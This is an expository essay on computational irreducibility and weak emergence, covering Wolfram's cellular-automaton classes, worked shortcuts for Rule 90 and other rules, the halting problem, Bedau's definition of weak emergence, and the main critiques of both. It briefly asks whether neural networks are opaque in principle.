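# Weak emergence, computational irreducibility and opacity in principle

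## What it means to derive a system's behaviour without running it

A process is computationally irreducible if no method yields its outcome substantially faster than working through the process itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named the idea in the 1980s. The philosopher Mark Bedau later used it to define what he calls weak emergence, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced terms for asking whether such a process is opaque to the people who study it. Somebody can write every rule and starting condition of an irreducible system on a single page and still be unable to say what it will be doing after a million steps without working out all million.

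A simulation derives a system's later state by applying the system's rule to every part at every step. A shortcut derives the same state in substantially fewer steps.

A pendulum has a shortcut. Take an ideal one, without friction, swinging through a small angle. To simulate it, cut time into slices of a thousandth of a second, work out the force on the bob from its position, correct its speed, move it a little, and begin again. Finding where the bob is after one hour takes 3.6 million rounds of this. The alternative is the formula that Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives as his example:

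x(t) = A cos(ωt)

Here x(t) is the bob's position at time t, A is the farthest it swings from the centre, and ω is the rate at which it swings back and forth. Calculating the position after one hour takes two multiplications and a cosine, and calculating it for a later time takes no more steps than for an earlier one.

Tabatabaei Ghomi contrasts the pendulum with a pinball machine. Physicists know the mechanics of balls and bumpers well, but nobody has a simple formula for the ball's position at time t, so one has to play the round or simulate it to find out. Nobody had the pendulum formula either before trigonometry, which he credits to Hipparchus in the second century BC. He asks why some future genius couldn't do for pinball what trigonometry did for the pendulum.

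### Cellular automata

Pinball is an imperfect example, because a real ball's path also depends on speeds and spins that nobody measures exactly. Much of the debate about irreducibility therefore concerns cellular automata, whose states are known exactly. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* reduces the design of such a system to four choices: the shape of the grid, the finite list of states a cell can have, which nearby cells count as neighbours, and the rule. Usually all the cells change at once. John von Neumann devised the first cellular automaton, with 29 states per cell, while trying to conceive a machine that could copy itself.

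Far smaller ones will do. The encyclopedia's example is a row of students in a classroom, each with or without a hat. A student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her has one on now. (If neither does, hats are out of fashion, and if both do, they have become too popular.) Write 1 for a hat and 0 for none. A student and her two neighbours can then stand in eight arrangements, and the rule amounts to one answer for each:

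| Left, self, right now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self at the next class | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this particular rule the student's own hat makes no difference, which is why 111 and 101 have the same answer.

Every other rule for a single row of two-state cells with nearest neighbours has the same top line but a different bottom line. The bottom line has eight places, each holding 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram, in *More Cellular Automata*, numbers them from 0 to 255 by reading the bottom line as a binary number. The hat rule's bottom line is 01011010, which is 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, so it is Rule 90. A rule's number also gives its bottom line. Since 110 is 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2, Rule 110 has the bottom line 01101110, and those eight digits fully specify how its cells change. Wolfram, in *[History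 of] numbering scheme*, dates the scheme to a 1983 paper and explains that he called these rules "elementary" because they are as simple as possible.

If Rule 90 starts with a single hat in the middle of a long row, the next class has two hats, one on either side of the middle seat. The class after that has two hats, each two seats from the middle, the next has four, and the one after has two, each four seats from the middle. Over many classes the rows form nested triangles that hardly anyone would guess from the rule. The encyclopedia quotes Joshua Epstein's phrase for this, "macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge". But surprise is a poor guide to whether a shortcut exists, and Rule 90 has a very good one. Measuring how good it is requires a way of counting steps.

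### Counting the steps

The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the size of its input. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with a colony that starts from one bacterium, where every bacterium divides once per generation and none dies. The problem is to find the number of bacteria after n generations.

The most literal method is to go through the colony one bacterium at a time and add one to the count for each division. That takes 1 addition in the first generation, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and 2ⁿ − 1 in total over n generations, or 1,048,575 for 20 generations.

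A little thought gives something better. The colony doubles every generation, so one can forget the individual bacteria and double the total 20 times.

An even faster method uses the fact that the answer after n generations is 2ⁿ. Repeated squaring reaches 2²⁰ in five multiplications: 2 × 2 = 4, 4 × 4 = 16, 16 × 2 = 32, 32 × 32 = 1,024, and 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576. For 40 generations, the literal method needs more than a trillion additions and doubling needs 40 steps, but repeated squaring needs only six multiplications, because going from 20 to 40 generations takes one more squaring.

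Computer scientists rank algorithms by how such counts grow as n grows. Here the three counts grow like 2ⁿ, n and the logarithm of n. The ranking applies to large inputs. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes a version of the doubling method, with wasted operations added to every round, that is slower than counting bacteria one at a time until about the tenth generation. After that it is faster, by a growing margin.

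Counting the bacteria one by one is the simulation. Doubling the count each generation is a shortcut because it doesn't track individual bacteria, but it still passes through every generation. The formula 2ⁿ is a closed form, which one can evaluate without going through the generations. Similarly, squaring the count for the tenth generation gives the count for the twentieth without working out the eleventh to the nineteenth. A shortcut can exist without a formula, though people often assume otherwise. Even if nobody could ever find the formula, doubling would still give the result long before the one-by-one count finished.

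A formula is not always a shortcut, because evaluating it can take as much work as the procedure it is meant to replace. Wilf (1982), in *What is an Answer?*, pointed out that every counting problem has a formula, namely "add 1 for each member of the set". This is correct but useless, because evaluating it requires listing the whole set. Wilf proposed treating a formula as an algorithm and measuring the work it takes. On his definition, a formula solves a counting problem effectively only if that work, divided by the work of listing everything, shrinks towards zero as the problem size n grows. Similarly, a formula for a pendulum's motion would be little use as a shortcut if evaluating it took longer than the swing itself.

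### Shortcuts inside cellular automata

The same method of counting works for the hat rule. To find the state of one cell after n steps, a simulation must update that cell at the last step, three cells at the step before, five at the step before that, and so on back to the first step. The total is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1), which equals n². For 1,024 steps, that is 1,048,576 updates.

Two steps of Rule 90 can be combined into one. A student's hat depends on her two neighbours one class earlier, and each of theirs depends on their own two neighbours the class before. Her own earlier hat therefore enters the calculation twice, once from each side, and under the "exactly one of the two" rule these contributions cancel. This leaves the same rule, with neighbours two seats away instead of one. By the same argument, four steps amount to the rule with neighbours four seats away, and ten doublings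 cover 1,024 steps. This is repeated squaring again, applied to a system that looked as if it had to be run. A student wears a hat at the 1,024th class after the first if and only if exactly one of the two students 1,024 seats to her left and right wore one in the starting row, so a single comparison replaces about a million updates.

Other elementary rules have shortcuts too. *Solving the initial value problem for cellular automata by pattern decomposition* (Fukś, 2025) reports explicit formulas for more than 60 of them, each giving a cell's state after n steps directly from the starting row. Under Rule 34, a cell is 1 after n steps exactly when the cell n places to its right started as 1 and that cell's left-hand neighbour started as 0. Under Rule 128, the cell's state is the product of all 2n + 1 starting cells within reach, so it is 1 only if they were all 1. Computing a cell's state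 after a thousand steps of Rule 128 therefore takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million updates. The work still grows with n, whereas Rule 34 only ever requires checking two starting cells.

To find the formula for Rule 140, Fukś writes out the state after two steps as an algebraic expression, simplifies it, does the same for three steps, and guesses the general formula from the pattern. He then proves it by checking that applying the rule once more turns the formula for n steps into the formula for n + 1. Rule 156 differs from Rule 140 in only one of the eight cases, but its formula is much harder to find. Fukś has to break the picture the rule produces into triangles, diagonals, strips and blinking columns, and describe each kind of piece separately. He suspects that the resulting expression is close to the most complicated his method can handle, and he knows of no general way to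 find the terms that the changed case adds. He has not solved Rule 110.

In other cases, running the system is the only known way to find out what it does. Bedau gives an example in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway devised on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions. Bedau says that one has no option but to watch to find out whether it will grow for ever, and that the growth stops after 1,103 steps. He compares this with a rule he calls All Life, which makes every cell alive at the next step whatever came before, so nobody needs to run it to know what it does. Both rules are short and exact,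 so the difference is not in how much people know about them. But Bedau asserts, and does not prove, that there is no option but to watch, and the same assertion about Rule 90 would have been wrong.

### Why an outcome may stay unknown

A person may be unable to predict what a system will do because they lack facts. A weather forecaster without readings from half the Pacific, for example, could forecast better with more instruments. A cellular automaton's behaviour depends only on its rule and starting row, so someone who knows both is not missing any facts.

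We may also know the facts but lack the computing power to derive the behaviour. Bedau's example is a detailed simulation of the world's weather, which was beyond the hardware of his day but would be possible on a fast enough machine.

The remaining possibility is that no derivation shorter than the simulation exists. To distinguish this from a lack of computing power, Bedau imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator", named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intellect able to compute the whole future from the present. The supercalculator makes no errors and calculates many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Bedau says its answers might look instantaneous to us, but for a system without a shortcut it would still have to work through every local interaction step by step, as we do.

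Only this last possibility is a candidate for opacity in principle, meaning opacity that would remain for any reasoner, however clever or fast. Better measurement can supply missing facts and better engineering can speed up slow machines, but neither can produce a derivation that does not exist. Still, the supercalculator does get the answer, though only by the long route. A further argument, which Humphreys's definitions help to frame, is needed to show that the lack of a shorter route should be called opacity.

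It is also hard in practice to tell whether a shortcut does not exist or nobody has found it yet. Bedau is explicit that his notion concerns which derivations exist, not which ones people have discovered. If a new Newton found a short derivation tomorrow, that would change our beliefs about the system but not the system itself. Wilf's article shows the risk of assuming that no shortcut exists. He took the common saying that there is no formula for the number of primes up to n to mean that there is no effective solution, that is, no method much faster than listing the primes. Two mathematicians at Bell Laboratories, Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko, then read a preprint and found such a method, which Wilf reported in a note added in proof. A long record of failure to find a shortcut is some evidence that none exists, but it is far from proof.

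It is still an open question whether any process really lacks a shorter derivation, or whether people have just not found the ones that exist. It is also unclear whether trained neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, belong with the R pentomino or with Rule 90. A network computes each output by multiplying and adding numbers that are all stored in a file. Anyone with the file has all the facts about the computation and, with adequate hardware, can work out any single output by running the network. If they still cannot predict what the network will do, either no shorter derivation exists or nobody has found it yet.

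## 1984 to 2002: Wolfram's claim that some processes have no shortcut

Wolfram holds that for most systems that look complicated, no shorter derivation exists. He suggested this cautiously in 1984 and argued for it from the theory of computation in 1985. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he extended it to nearly every process in nature.

### Four classes of automata

For *Cellular automata as models of complexity*, Wolfram (1984) ran many different automata from random starting rows and sorted the results into four classes. He also changed a single starting cell, ran each automaton again, and looked at how far the difference spread.

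| Class | What a random starting row becomes | Effect of changing one starting cell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every cell is the same | None in the end | Rule 128 |
| 2 | Simple structures that stay fixed or repeat | Stays within a limited region | Rule 4 |
| 3 | Chaos that never repeats | Spreads steadily without limit | Rule 126 |
| 4 | Complicated local structures, some of which travel | Spreads irregularly | Rule 110 |

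Wolfram wrote that predicting an automaton effectively requires a "short-cut". Classes 1 and 2 clearly have short-cuts, but he suggested that classes 3 and 4 may in general have none. His wording was guarded, especially about the chaotic rules of class 3, where he thought that probably only a small fraction of starting rows required simulation. A year later he expected most class 3 rules to be irreducible.

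The classes have not held up well. Cosma Shalizi wrote in his review, *Stephen Wolfram, A New Kind of Science*, that nobody, including Wolfram, ever managed to make them more precise. Lawrence Gray, in *A Mathematician Looks at Wolfram's New Kind of Science* (2003), gave the example of Rule 184, a toy model of traffic in which a car moves one place to the right whenever the space ahead is free. Rule 184 can behave like class 1, 2 or 3, depending on the starting row.

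Rule 90, the hat rule, has an excellent shortcut whichever class it belongs to, and reviewers of the same book put it in different classes. Gray reported that Wolfram places it in class 3 with the random-looking Rule 30, because the two look very similar from most starting rows. Rudy Rucker (2003), in a review also titled *A New Kind of Science*, listed it in class 2, where he put rules that produce nested patterns.

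### Rule 90 at step one million

A cell is black if its state is 1 and white if it is 0. As with the hats, when the number of steps is a power of two, a single black cell becomes two, one that many places to the left of where it started and one that many to the right. Any other number of steps is a sum of powers of two. Five steps, for example, are four steps and then one. The first four steps leave black cells at −4 and +4, and the fifth replaces them with black cells at −5, −3, +3 and +5.

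In general, a cell is black after t steps if one can reach it from the middle by moving each of the powers of two that make up t once, either left or right. No two sets of choices end at the same cell, so nothing cancels. Let k be the total distance moved to the right. The distance moved to the left is then t − k, and the cell's position is

x = k − (t − k), so k = (t + x)/2

The binary digits of a number list the powers of two that make it up. The cell at position x is therefore black exactly when every binary digit 1 of k is also a 1 in t. (If k isn't a whole number between 0 and t, the cell is white.)

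Pascal's triangle gives the same result. Each entry C(t, k), a binomial coefficient, is the sum of the two entries above it, and Rule 90 computes only whether that sum is odd. So the cell is black exactly when C(t, k) is odd.

Take t = 1,000,000, which is 11110100001001000000 in binary, or

524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64

For k = 576, which is 512 + 64, both powers are in the list, so the cell is black. For k = 577, which is 512 + 64 + 1, the 1 is not in the list, so the cell is white. The cells are 998,848 and 998,846 places left of the middle. Each answer takes about twenty digit comparisons, whereas simulating all the cells that can affect it would take a trillion updates.

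The shortcut works for any starting row, even a random one, from which Rule 90 looks as disorderly as Rule 30. Wolfram called Rule 90 additive, which means that one can work out the pattern from each black starting cell separately and then superpose the patterns. The number 1,000,000 has seven 1s in binary, so there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of left and right moves. A cell's state at step one million therefore depends on only 128 cells of the starting row, and it is black if an odd number of them are black.

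Nobody had a comparable method for Rule 30 when Gray wrote. Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's current colour at the next step if the cell and its right neighbour are both white now, and the opposite colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, this produces some regularity near the left edge and apparent randomness elsewhere. Wolfram's software Mathematica used the colours in the middle column to generate random numbers, and Wolfram has since offered prizes for proofs about that column.

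The best mathematical result Gray knew of was Erica Jen's proof that, from this start, the sequence of colours in any two adjacent cells is not periodic. This is much weaker than a proof that there is no shortcut. For example, under Rule 90, the cell just to the right of the middle is black at steps 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, a pattern that never becomes periodic but is very easy to predict.

### The argument from universal computers

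Appearances can't settle whether a shortcut exists, so Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, started instead from the observation that a computer is a physical system. He argued that physicists can take shortcuts when their calculations are more sophisticated than any the system under study can perform, but that they have no such advantage over a system that is itself a computer.

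The relevant kind of computer is a universal one, which can carry out any computation if given the right program. Alan Turing described such a machine in the 1930s, one that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. A cellular automaton is universal if its rule can carry out any program written into its starting cells. Conway and others sketched how the Game of Life could do this, and Matthew Cook proved in the 1990s that Rule 110 is universal too, as Wolfram had conjectured.

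The 2002 book added what Wolfram calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to the principle, almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are computations "of equivalent sophistication". With this added, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some systems with very simple rules are universal computers.
2. Almost every process that is not obviously simple is equivalent to them.
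3. Anything that makes predictions is also a physical system that computes, so it is no more powerful than a universal computer.
4. In general, then, a predictor cannot find the outcome of such a process much faster than the process itself produces it.

If Wolfram's argument works, greater intelligence would not help anyone find a shortcut. In his note *Philosophical implications*, he wrote that above a certain threshold all possible intelligences are ultimately equivalent, and that irreducibility is a new kind of limit to knowledge. This is close to what opacity in principle requires.

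Proofs such as Cook's establish the first premise. The third is plausible, and Wolfram said in 1985 that it assumes physical systems hold a finite density of information and transmit it at a finite rate in a space of finitely many dimensions. But even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion doesn't follow directly, because "powerful" can refer either to which computations a machine can do at all, which is what universality concerns, or to how fast it can do them, which is what the conclusion is about.

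Wolfram's remark that a computer can find its own outcome only by following it through concerns speed. If a program could always predict a computer's outcome in the square root of the number of steps the computer takes, it could predict a million steps in a thousand. The computer could also run this program, so the program could predict its own thousand steps in about thirty. Repeating this would reduce almost every computation to little more than the time needed to read its input. Computer scientists have proved that many computations take longer than that, so no such program can work for every input.

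This reasoning assumes that the computer can run the predictor without slowing it down much. Wolfram allowed that a universal automaton may need a number of steps polynomial in t to carry out a computation of t steps. If it needs t³ steps, a million steps of the automaton carry out a computation of only 100 steps. Even if that computation has no shortcut, this shows only that predicting the automaton takes at least about 100 steps, which is still far fewer than a million.

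The problem was worse for Rule 110 because, as Gray pointed out, Cook's construction writes its data in unary, where the number n takes n marks, and this makes it exponentially slow. A million steps of Rule 110 would carry out only about twenty steps of the original computation, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Rule 90's shortcut also takes about twenty digit comparisons to cover a million steps, so Cook's construction did not rule out an equally good shortcut for Rule 110.

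Universality also doesn't make every run of a system hard to predict. A universal computer can run a program that only blinks. Rule 110, started from a single black cell, goes through a complicated sequence for 2,780 steps and then, as Gray reported, settles into a predictable pattern. We can therefore predict its state at step one million, even though the rule is universal.

### What the halting problem rules out

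Wolfram also drew on Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose someone had written such a program, H. One could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". If D is given its own text, it stops only if H's answer was that it would run for ever, and runs for ever only if H's answer was that it would stop. H's answer is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

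A universal automaton can carry out any program, so the same limit applies to it. Wolfram's 1984 example was whether a starting pattern will ever die out. If the automaton is universal, this question is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the correct answer for every starting pattern.

Turing's result concerns all inputs and unlimited time. Anyone can find out whether a pattern has died out by step one million by running the automaton for a million steps, and Turing's proof does not settle whether a faster method exists. Suppose someone found a way to compute the state of Rule 110 at any chosen step in a few dozen operations. They could check steps one million, one billion and one trillion and find the pattern still alive each time, but they still wouldn't know whether it ever dies. The halting problem would remain unsolvable even though every particular step was easy to predict.

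Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that although no single procedure can cover all cases, many procedures could each cover a broad range of them. He thinks the halting problem is the closest reading of what Wolfram presented, and concludes that it does not prevent scientists from predicting particular natural processes. Wolfram ended the 1985 paper by conceding that simpler computations may still answer some questions about irreducible systems.

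### Is almost everything a universal computer?

Wolfram relies on the Principle of Computational Equivalence to generalize from a few universal automata to almost every complicated process. Gray found very little hard evidence for the principle in the book. He objected that Wolfram leaves "obviously simple" almost undefined, beyond including systems that settle into cycles or follow some other easily detected pattern. He also dismissed Wolfram's belief that Rule 30 is universal as "sheer wishful thinking".

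Rucker tried to turn the principle into a precise mathematical statement. He counted a machine as simple if some program can always decide whether it will stop, and he took "of equivalent sophistication" to mean universal. The principle then becomes the claim that every machine whose halting problem is unsolvable is universal. Logicians have known since the 1950s that this is false, because some machines have an unsolvable halting problem but are not universal.

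Wolfram had anticipated this objection, and Rucker found two replies in the book. The first is that the principle covers only "almost all" processes, and the in-between machines almost never occur naturally. The second is that logicians build these machines out of universal ones, so they are equally sophisticated. Rucker did not find the second reply very convincing. He answered the first by comparing these machines to transcendental numbers, which solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The earliest known examples, which Joseph Liouville constructed in 1844, looked artificial, but within forty years mathematicians had proved that e and π are transcendental. Rucker suggested that some natural process might likewise turn out to lie in between, and that Rule 30 could be one.

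Gray doubted that even universal systems are all equivalent. A Turing machine changes one symbol at a time, while a cellular automaton updates all its cells together. Some automata can imitate any other automaton on the same kind of grid, all cells at once, while slowing down only by a constant factor. The Game of Life seems to be one of them. Gray thought it highly unlikely that Rule 110 is another, though he had no proof.

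Most of Wolfram's own evidence came from computer experiments, and Gray showed how these can mislead. The book features a two-dimensional automaton that grows from a row of live cells into a shape that Wolfram described as close to a circle, pictured after 400 steps. Gray ran the same rule from a slightly different row, which Cook had found. The pattern grew as a disc for roughly 2,700 steps, and then a spike shot out of the left side and became an apparently permanent peak. Gray saw no spike when he ran Wolfram's own starting row for more than 10,000 steps, but he conjectured that one would eventually form unless some other strange feature formed first. An experiment that stops at 400 steps can't rule this out. Similarly, a pattern that has looked random for as many steps as anyone has run may still have a shortcut.

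The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also thought Wolfram was overstating his case. Aaronson's *Book Review* (2002) covers both the book's conjectures about computational complexity and its physics. The review's best-known result is that Wolfram's proposed model of the universe cannot be compatible with both special relativity and the violations of Bell's inequality, which are correlations that quantum mechanics predicts between distant particles. This is a serious flaw in the model, but it does not affect whether automata have shortcuts.

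### How many steps count as a shortcut

In the book, Wolfram wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system goes through. Tabatabaei Ghomi, who quotes the sentence without the word "almost", calls it "utterly ambiguous" because Wolfram does not make clear what counts as that many steps and gives no formal proof.

Taken literally, the sentence would make every cellular automaton reducible. Under any elementary rule, a cell's state ten steps from now depends on the current states of 21 cells, itself and the ten on either side. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to colour 21 cells, so one can compute the result for each once and store it in a table. After that, a single lookup replaces 100 updates, and a million steps take 100,000 rounds of lookups. The saving grows with the size of the table, and it is the same for Rule 30 and Rule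 110 as for Rule 90.

Rucker, who has described himself as a friend of Wolfram's and a big fan of his work, made this objection in general terms, noting that a machine with more internal states can always do a computation "in chunks". He suggested a reply for Wolfram, which is that a better machine only divides the time by a fixed factor, while an irreducible process lacks the much larger, logarithmic saving that a formula gives. But he complained that Wolfram never formally defines irreducibility and doesn't discuss the difficulty. The second complaint may be too strong, since Wolfram's notes to the book's section on irreducibility include entries headed "More complicated rules" and "Speed-up theorems".

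Rucker's suggested reply would deal with the lookup table, but it doesn't settle the many possible speedups between a fixed factor and a reduction to logarithmic time. A method that predicted a million steps of Rule 30 in a thousand steps, and a trillion in a million, would save far more than any fixed table could and far less than the formula for Rule 90 does. Without a formal definition, nobody could say whether such a method would show that Rule 30 is reducible.

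## 1994 to 2010: weak emergence as derivability only by simulation

Wolfram did not formally define irreducibility, but other researchers were already using the same idea to define emergence, in which a whole system has properties that its parts lack. Darley (1994), in *Emergent Phenomena and Complexity*, described emergent systems as those in which "even perfect knowledge and understanding may give us no predictive information". He argued that the best way to predict such a system is to simulate it, but he thought scientists could still do interesting work on these systems.

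Darley's criterion requires simulation to be the best method, so applying it means comparing the computation needed for simulation with that needed for every alternative. Bedau's definition, which he first published in 1997, requires simulation to be the only method. He also wanted the definition to solve an old philosophical puzzle.

### Dependence and autonomy

Bedau took dependence and autonomy to be the two hallmarks of emergence. A traffic jam, for example, depends entirely on what its cars do, because every delay comes from one car blocking another. But the jam also seems somewhat independent of them, because people would have been just as late if different cars had been on the road. Dependence and autonomy seem to conflict, and Bedau compared accepting both to "viewing something as both transparent and opaque".

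He answered that "emergence" covers at least three different things. The broadest is nominal emergence. A property is nominally emergent if wholes can have it and their parts can't. For example, a cup of water is fluid though a single molecule is not, and a set of points can be a circle though a single point has no shape. This isn't puzzling. Anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can conclude at once that they form a circle.

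A strongly emergent property depends on the parts but has causal powers that nothing about the parts explains. Consciousness is the usual candidate. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that if small-scale causes suffice for every small-scale event, large-scale causes of those events are redundant. Bedau accepted that strong emergence is possible but found no role for it in science. He wrote that virtually all attempts to give evidence for it focus on a single "moribund example", Roger Sperry's explanation of consciousness from the 1960s.

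Weak emergence falls between these two. A weakly emergent property is nothing more than the parts and their interactions, and it has no causal powers beyond theirs. It is autonomous only in that explaining it from the parts takes an especially long derivation. Bedau argued that large-scale things can then act on small ones without any mystery. For example, a wave that demolishes a sandcastle moves particular grains of sand without violating the laws of physics.

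### The definition

Bedau's definition applies to what he calls locally reducible systems. In such a system, every large-scale object consists entirely of small-scale parts and has its large-scale properties only because of the properties and arrangement of those parts. Explicit rules determine how each part changes, given its own state and its neighbours' states.

The micro facts are these rules plus the state and location of every part. They also include any entry or exit of parts and, if the rules leave something to chance, the outcome of each chance event. A nominally emergent property of a locally reducible system S is weakly emergent exactly when it is "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation".

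A simulation can always derive the large-scale properties of a locally reducible system, so "derivable" excludes strong emergence and "only" excludes cases like the circle. The definition is relative to a choice of levels, so a property could be weakly emergent with respect to molecules but not with respect to cells, though Bedau regarded this as just an abstract possibility. A derivation in his sense need not be a forecast, because if a system has chance events, nobody can carry out the derivation until they know how each one turned out.

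In the slightly different 1997 wording, which Berenstain quotes in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a large-scale state of a system S is weakly emergent if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". D is the rule for the system's parts, and the external conditions are the starting state and anything that later reaches the system from outside. The later version calls all of these micro facts.

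### Three rules on one grid

Bedau's main examples are three cellular automata that share a two-dimensional grid and differ only in their rule. Under All Life, every cell is alive after one step. Under Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if at least one of its eight neighbours is alive, and a live cell never dies. A single live cell therefore grows into a 3 × 3 square, then a 5 × 5 square, and after t steps the square is 2t + 1 cells wide.

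The R pentomino is a vertical strip of three live cells, with a fourth to the left of the middle one and a fifth to the right of the top one. It occupies all but four of the places in a 3 × 3 box. Under Spreading Life the box grows by one cell on every side at each step, and the live cells continue to fill all but four of its places. The number of live cells after t steps is therefore

(2t + 3)² − 4

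For t = 1,103 this gives 2,209² − 4 = 4,879,677, and nobody has to watch the pattern grow to find that out.

Nobody has such a formula for the R pentomino in the Game of Life, although many other patterns in the game are also easy to predict. A single live cell dies at the next step. A 2 × 2 block never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no cell outside it has more than two. A row of three live cells, called a blinker, alternates between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. A glider gun fires gliders at regular intervals, so the number of live cells grows forever.

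The R pentomino produces gliders, and it would grow for ever if it kept producing them. Bedau reports that its growth stops at step 1,103, when it consists of unchanging patterns and blinkers that fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells. He leaves out six gliders, which have escaped by then and never stop moving. With them included, the pattern has 116 live cells from then on, spread over an area that expands for ever. Bedau is still right that growth stops, because he defines it by the number of live cells.

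He also tried slight changes to the rule. In 3-3 Life, cells are born and survive only with exactly three live neighbours, and random starting patterns quickly collapse into a few isolated remnants. In 2-2 Life, where the required number is two, almost any starting pattern produces a chaotic "slime" that spreads without end. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict the general outcome of either rule, though not the exact arrangement of cells.

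Bedau holds that even the general outcome is weakly emergent. People know that 3-3 Life always collapses only from watching many runs, and he counts only exact inferences from the micro facts as derivations. On this view, a property can be weakly emergent and still be easy to predict from experience. Tabatabaei Ghomi later argued more generally that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. If somebody proved from the rule that every pattern in 3-3 Life collapses, the absence of endless growth would no longer be weakly emergent, and Bedau doesn't show that no such proof exists.

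### Which derivations exist

Bedau's strongest claim is that weak emergence reflects "the formal limitations of any possible derivation performed by any possible device or entity", so he says even his Laplacian supercalculator would have to simulate.

This is true of the supercalculator by definition, because a property derivable only by simulation can't be derived in any other way, however fast the calculator is. The claim that some actual property, such as the end of the R pentomino's growth, meets the definition still needs support, and Bedau gives examples but no proof. In 1997, as Berenstain quotes him, he wrote that "with few exceptions" it is impossible to derive the behaviour of large-scale states in the Game of Life without simulation. As with Rule 110, universality alone doesn't establish that any particular pattern's behaviour is derivable only by simulation.

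Read literally, the definition doesn't cover even the R pentomino, because a lookup table like the one for elementary rules works here too. A table with an entry for each of the 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible 5 × 5 blocks of cells lets one advance two steps at a time and skip every other state. The supercalculator could use a much larger table and skip many more.

A simpler trick is to take "the R pentomino stops growing" as a premise and derive the answer in one line. Bedau's wording excludes this because the derivation has to start from the micro facts, which don't include the record of an earlier run. His wording doesn't exclude the table, which follows from the rule alone.

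Bedau conceded that drawing a sharp line between weakly emergent properties and the rest is an oversimplification, and described a spectrum instead. His core notion covers properties that can be derived, even in principle, only by a finite and feasible simulation. A slightly weaker notion covers properties that can be derived without simulation in principle but not in practice. A slightly stronger one covers properties that would require an infinite simulation or one too long to carry out.

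The weaker notion is easier to apply to real science, but it no longer includes the claim about every possible entity. If a shortcut exists that people can't use, the system may be opaque to them but not in principle.

### From derivation to explanation

In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) redefined weak emergence as "explanatory incompressibility", shifting the central idea from derivation to explanation. A system's large-scale properties have an explanation in terms of its parts, but that explanation cannot be shortened. It has to follow the local causes and effects one after another, which Bedau called "crawling the causal web".

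He explained that his earlier talk of derivations had never committed him to Carl Hempel's theory, on which explaining an event means deducing it from laws. He was content with "a much more loose and informal notion of explanation". This makes weak emergence easier to apply to traffic or living things, where nobody writes out formal derivations. It also makes the definition harder to test, because the steps of a derivation are already difficult to count and an informal explanation has no agreed length.

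The 2008 paper also considers only agents with "no magical abilities", such as infinite storage. This rules out an agent that has stored the outcome of every starting pattern on an infinite grid, but not one that has stored a table of 34 million entries, which fits on an ordinary computer.

### Is weak emergence only about knowledge?

Bedau's 2008 paper replied to critics who thought weak emergence exists only in the mind. Some contrasted it with strong emergence, which would involve new causal powers in the world. Others thought that people call something emergent only because they don't yet know a better explanation, or that whether an explanation is complex depends on human abilities. Bedau answered that weak emergence is a particular kind of complex structure in the causal network itself, whether or not anyone tries to understand it.

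According to Berenstain, the philosopher Jessica Wilson objected that being underivable without simulation is a fact about what people can know, and is compatible with the whole being nothing more than its parts. Bedau had also pointed to the large-scale patterns that such systems often produce. Wilson replied that incompressibility and patterns can each occur without the other. The presence of a pattern also doesn't show that it has any existence or causal power of its own.

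Part of this dispute is about the word "metaphysical". The square root of 2 is irrational because no ratio of whole numbers equals it. Nobody can write down such a ratio, but that is due to the number rather than to mathematicians' skills. Similarly, if a property has no short derivation, that is a fact about the system. Wilson could accept this and still deny that the property is anything over and above the parts, as Bedau himself does. The question of opacity in principle depends on whether the lack of a short derivation is objective, so Wilson's objection has little bearing on it.

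Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, tried to support the objectivity with a mathematical result. To answer the worry that future mathematicians might find shortcuts for every system that now seems to need simulation, he relied on a 1992 paper by Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis about groups of identical machines. At each step a central rule counts how many machines are in each state and sends them all the same signal, 0 or 1, which determines how they change.

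If the central rule doesn't refer to any particular state (for example, "send 0 if every state is equally common, and otherwise send 1"), predicting the state of the machines at a distant time T is easy. The running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If the rule does depend on particular states, the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Huneman concluded that even infinite cognitive abilities would not remove the difference between the two kinds of system.

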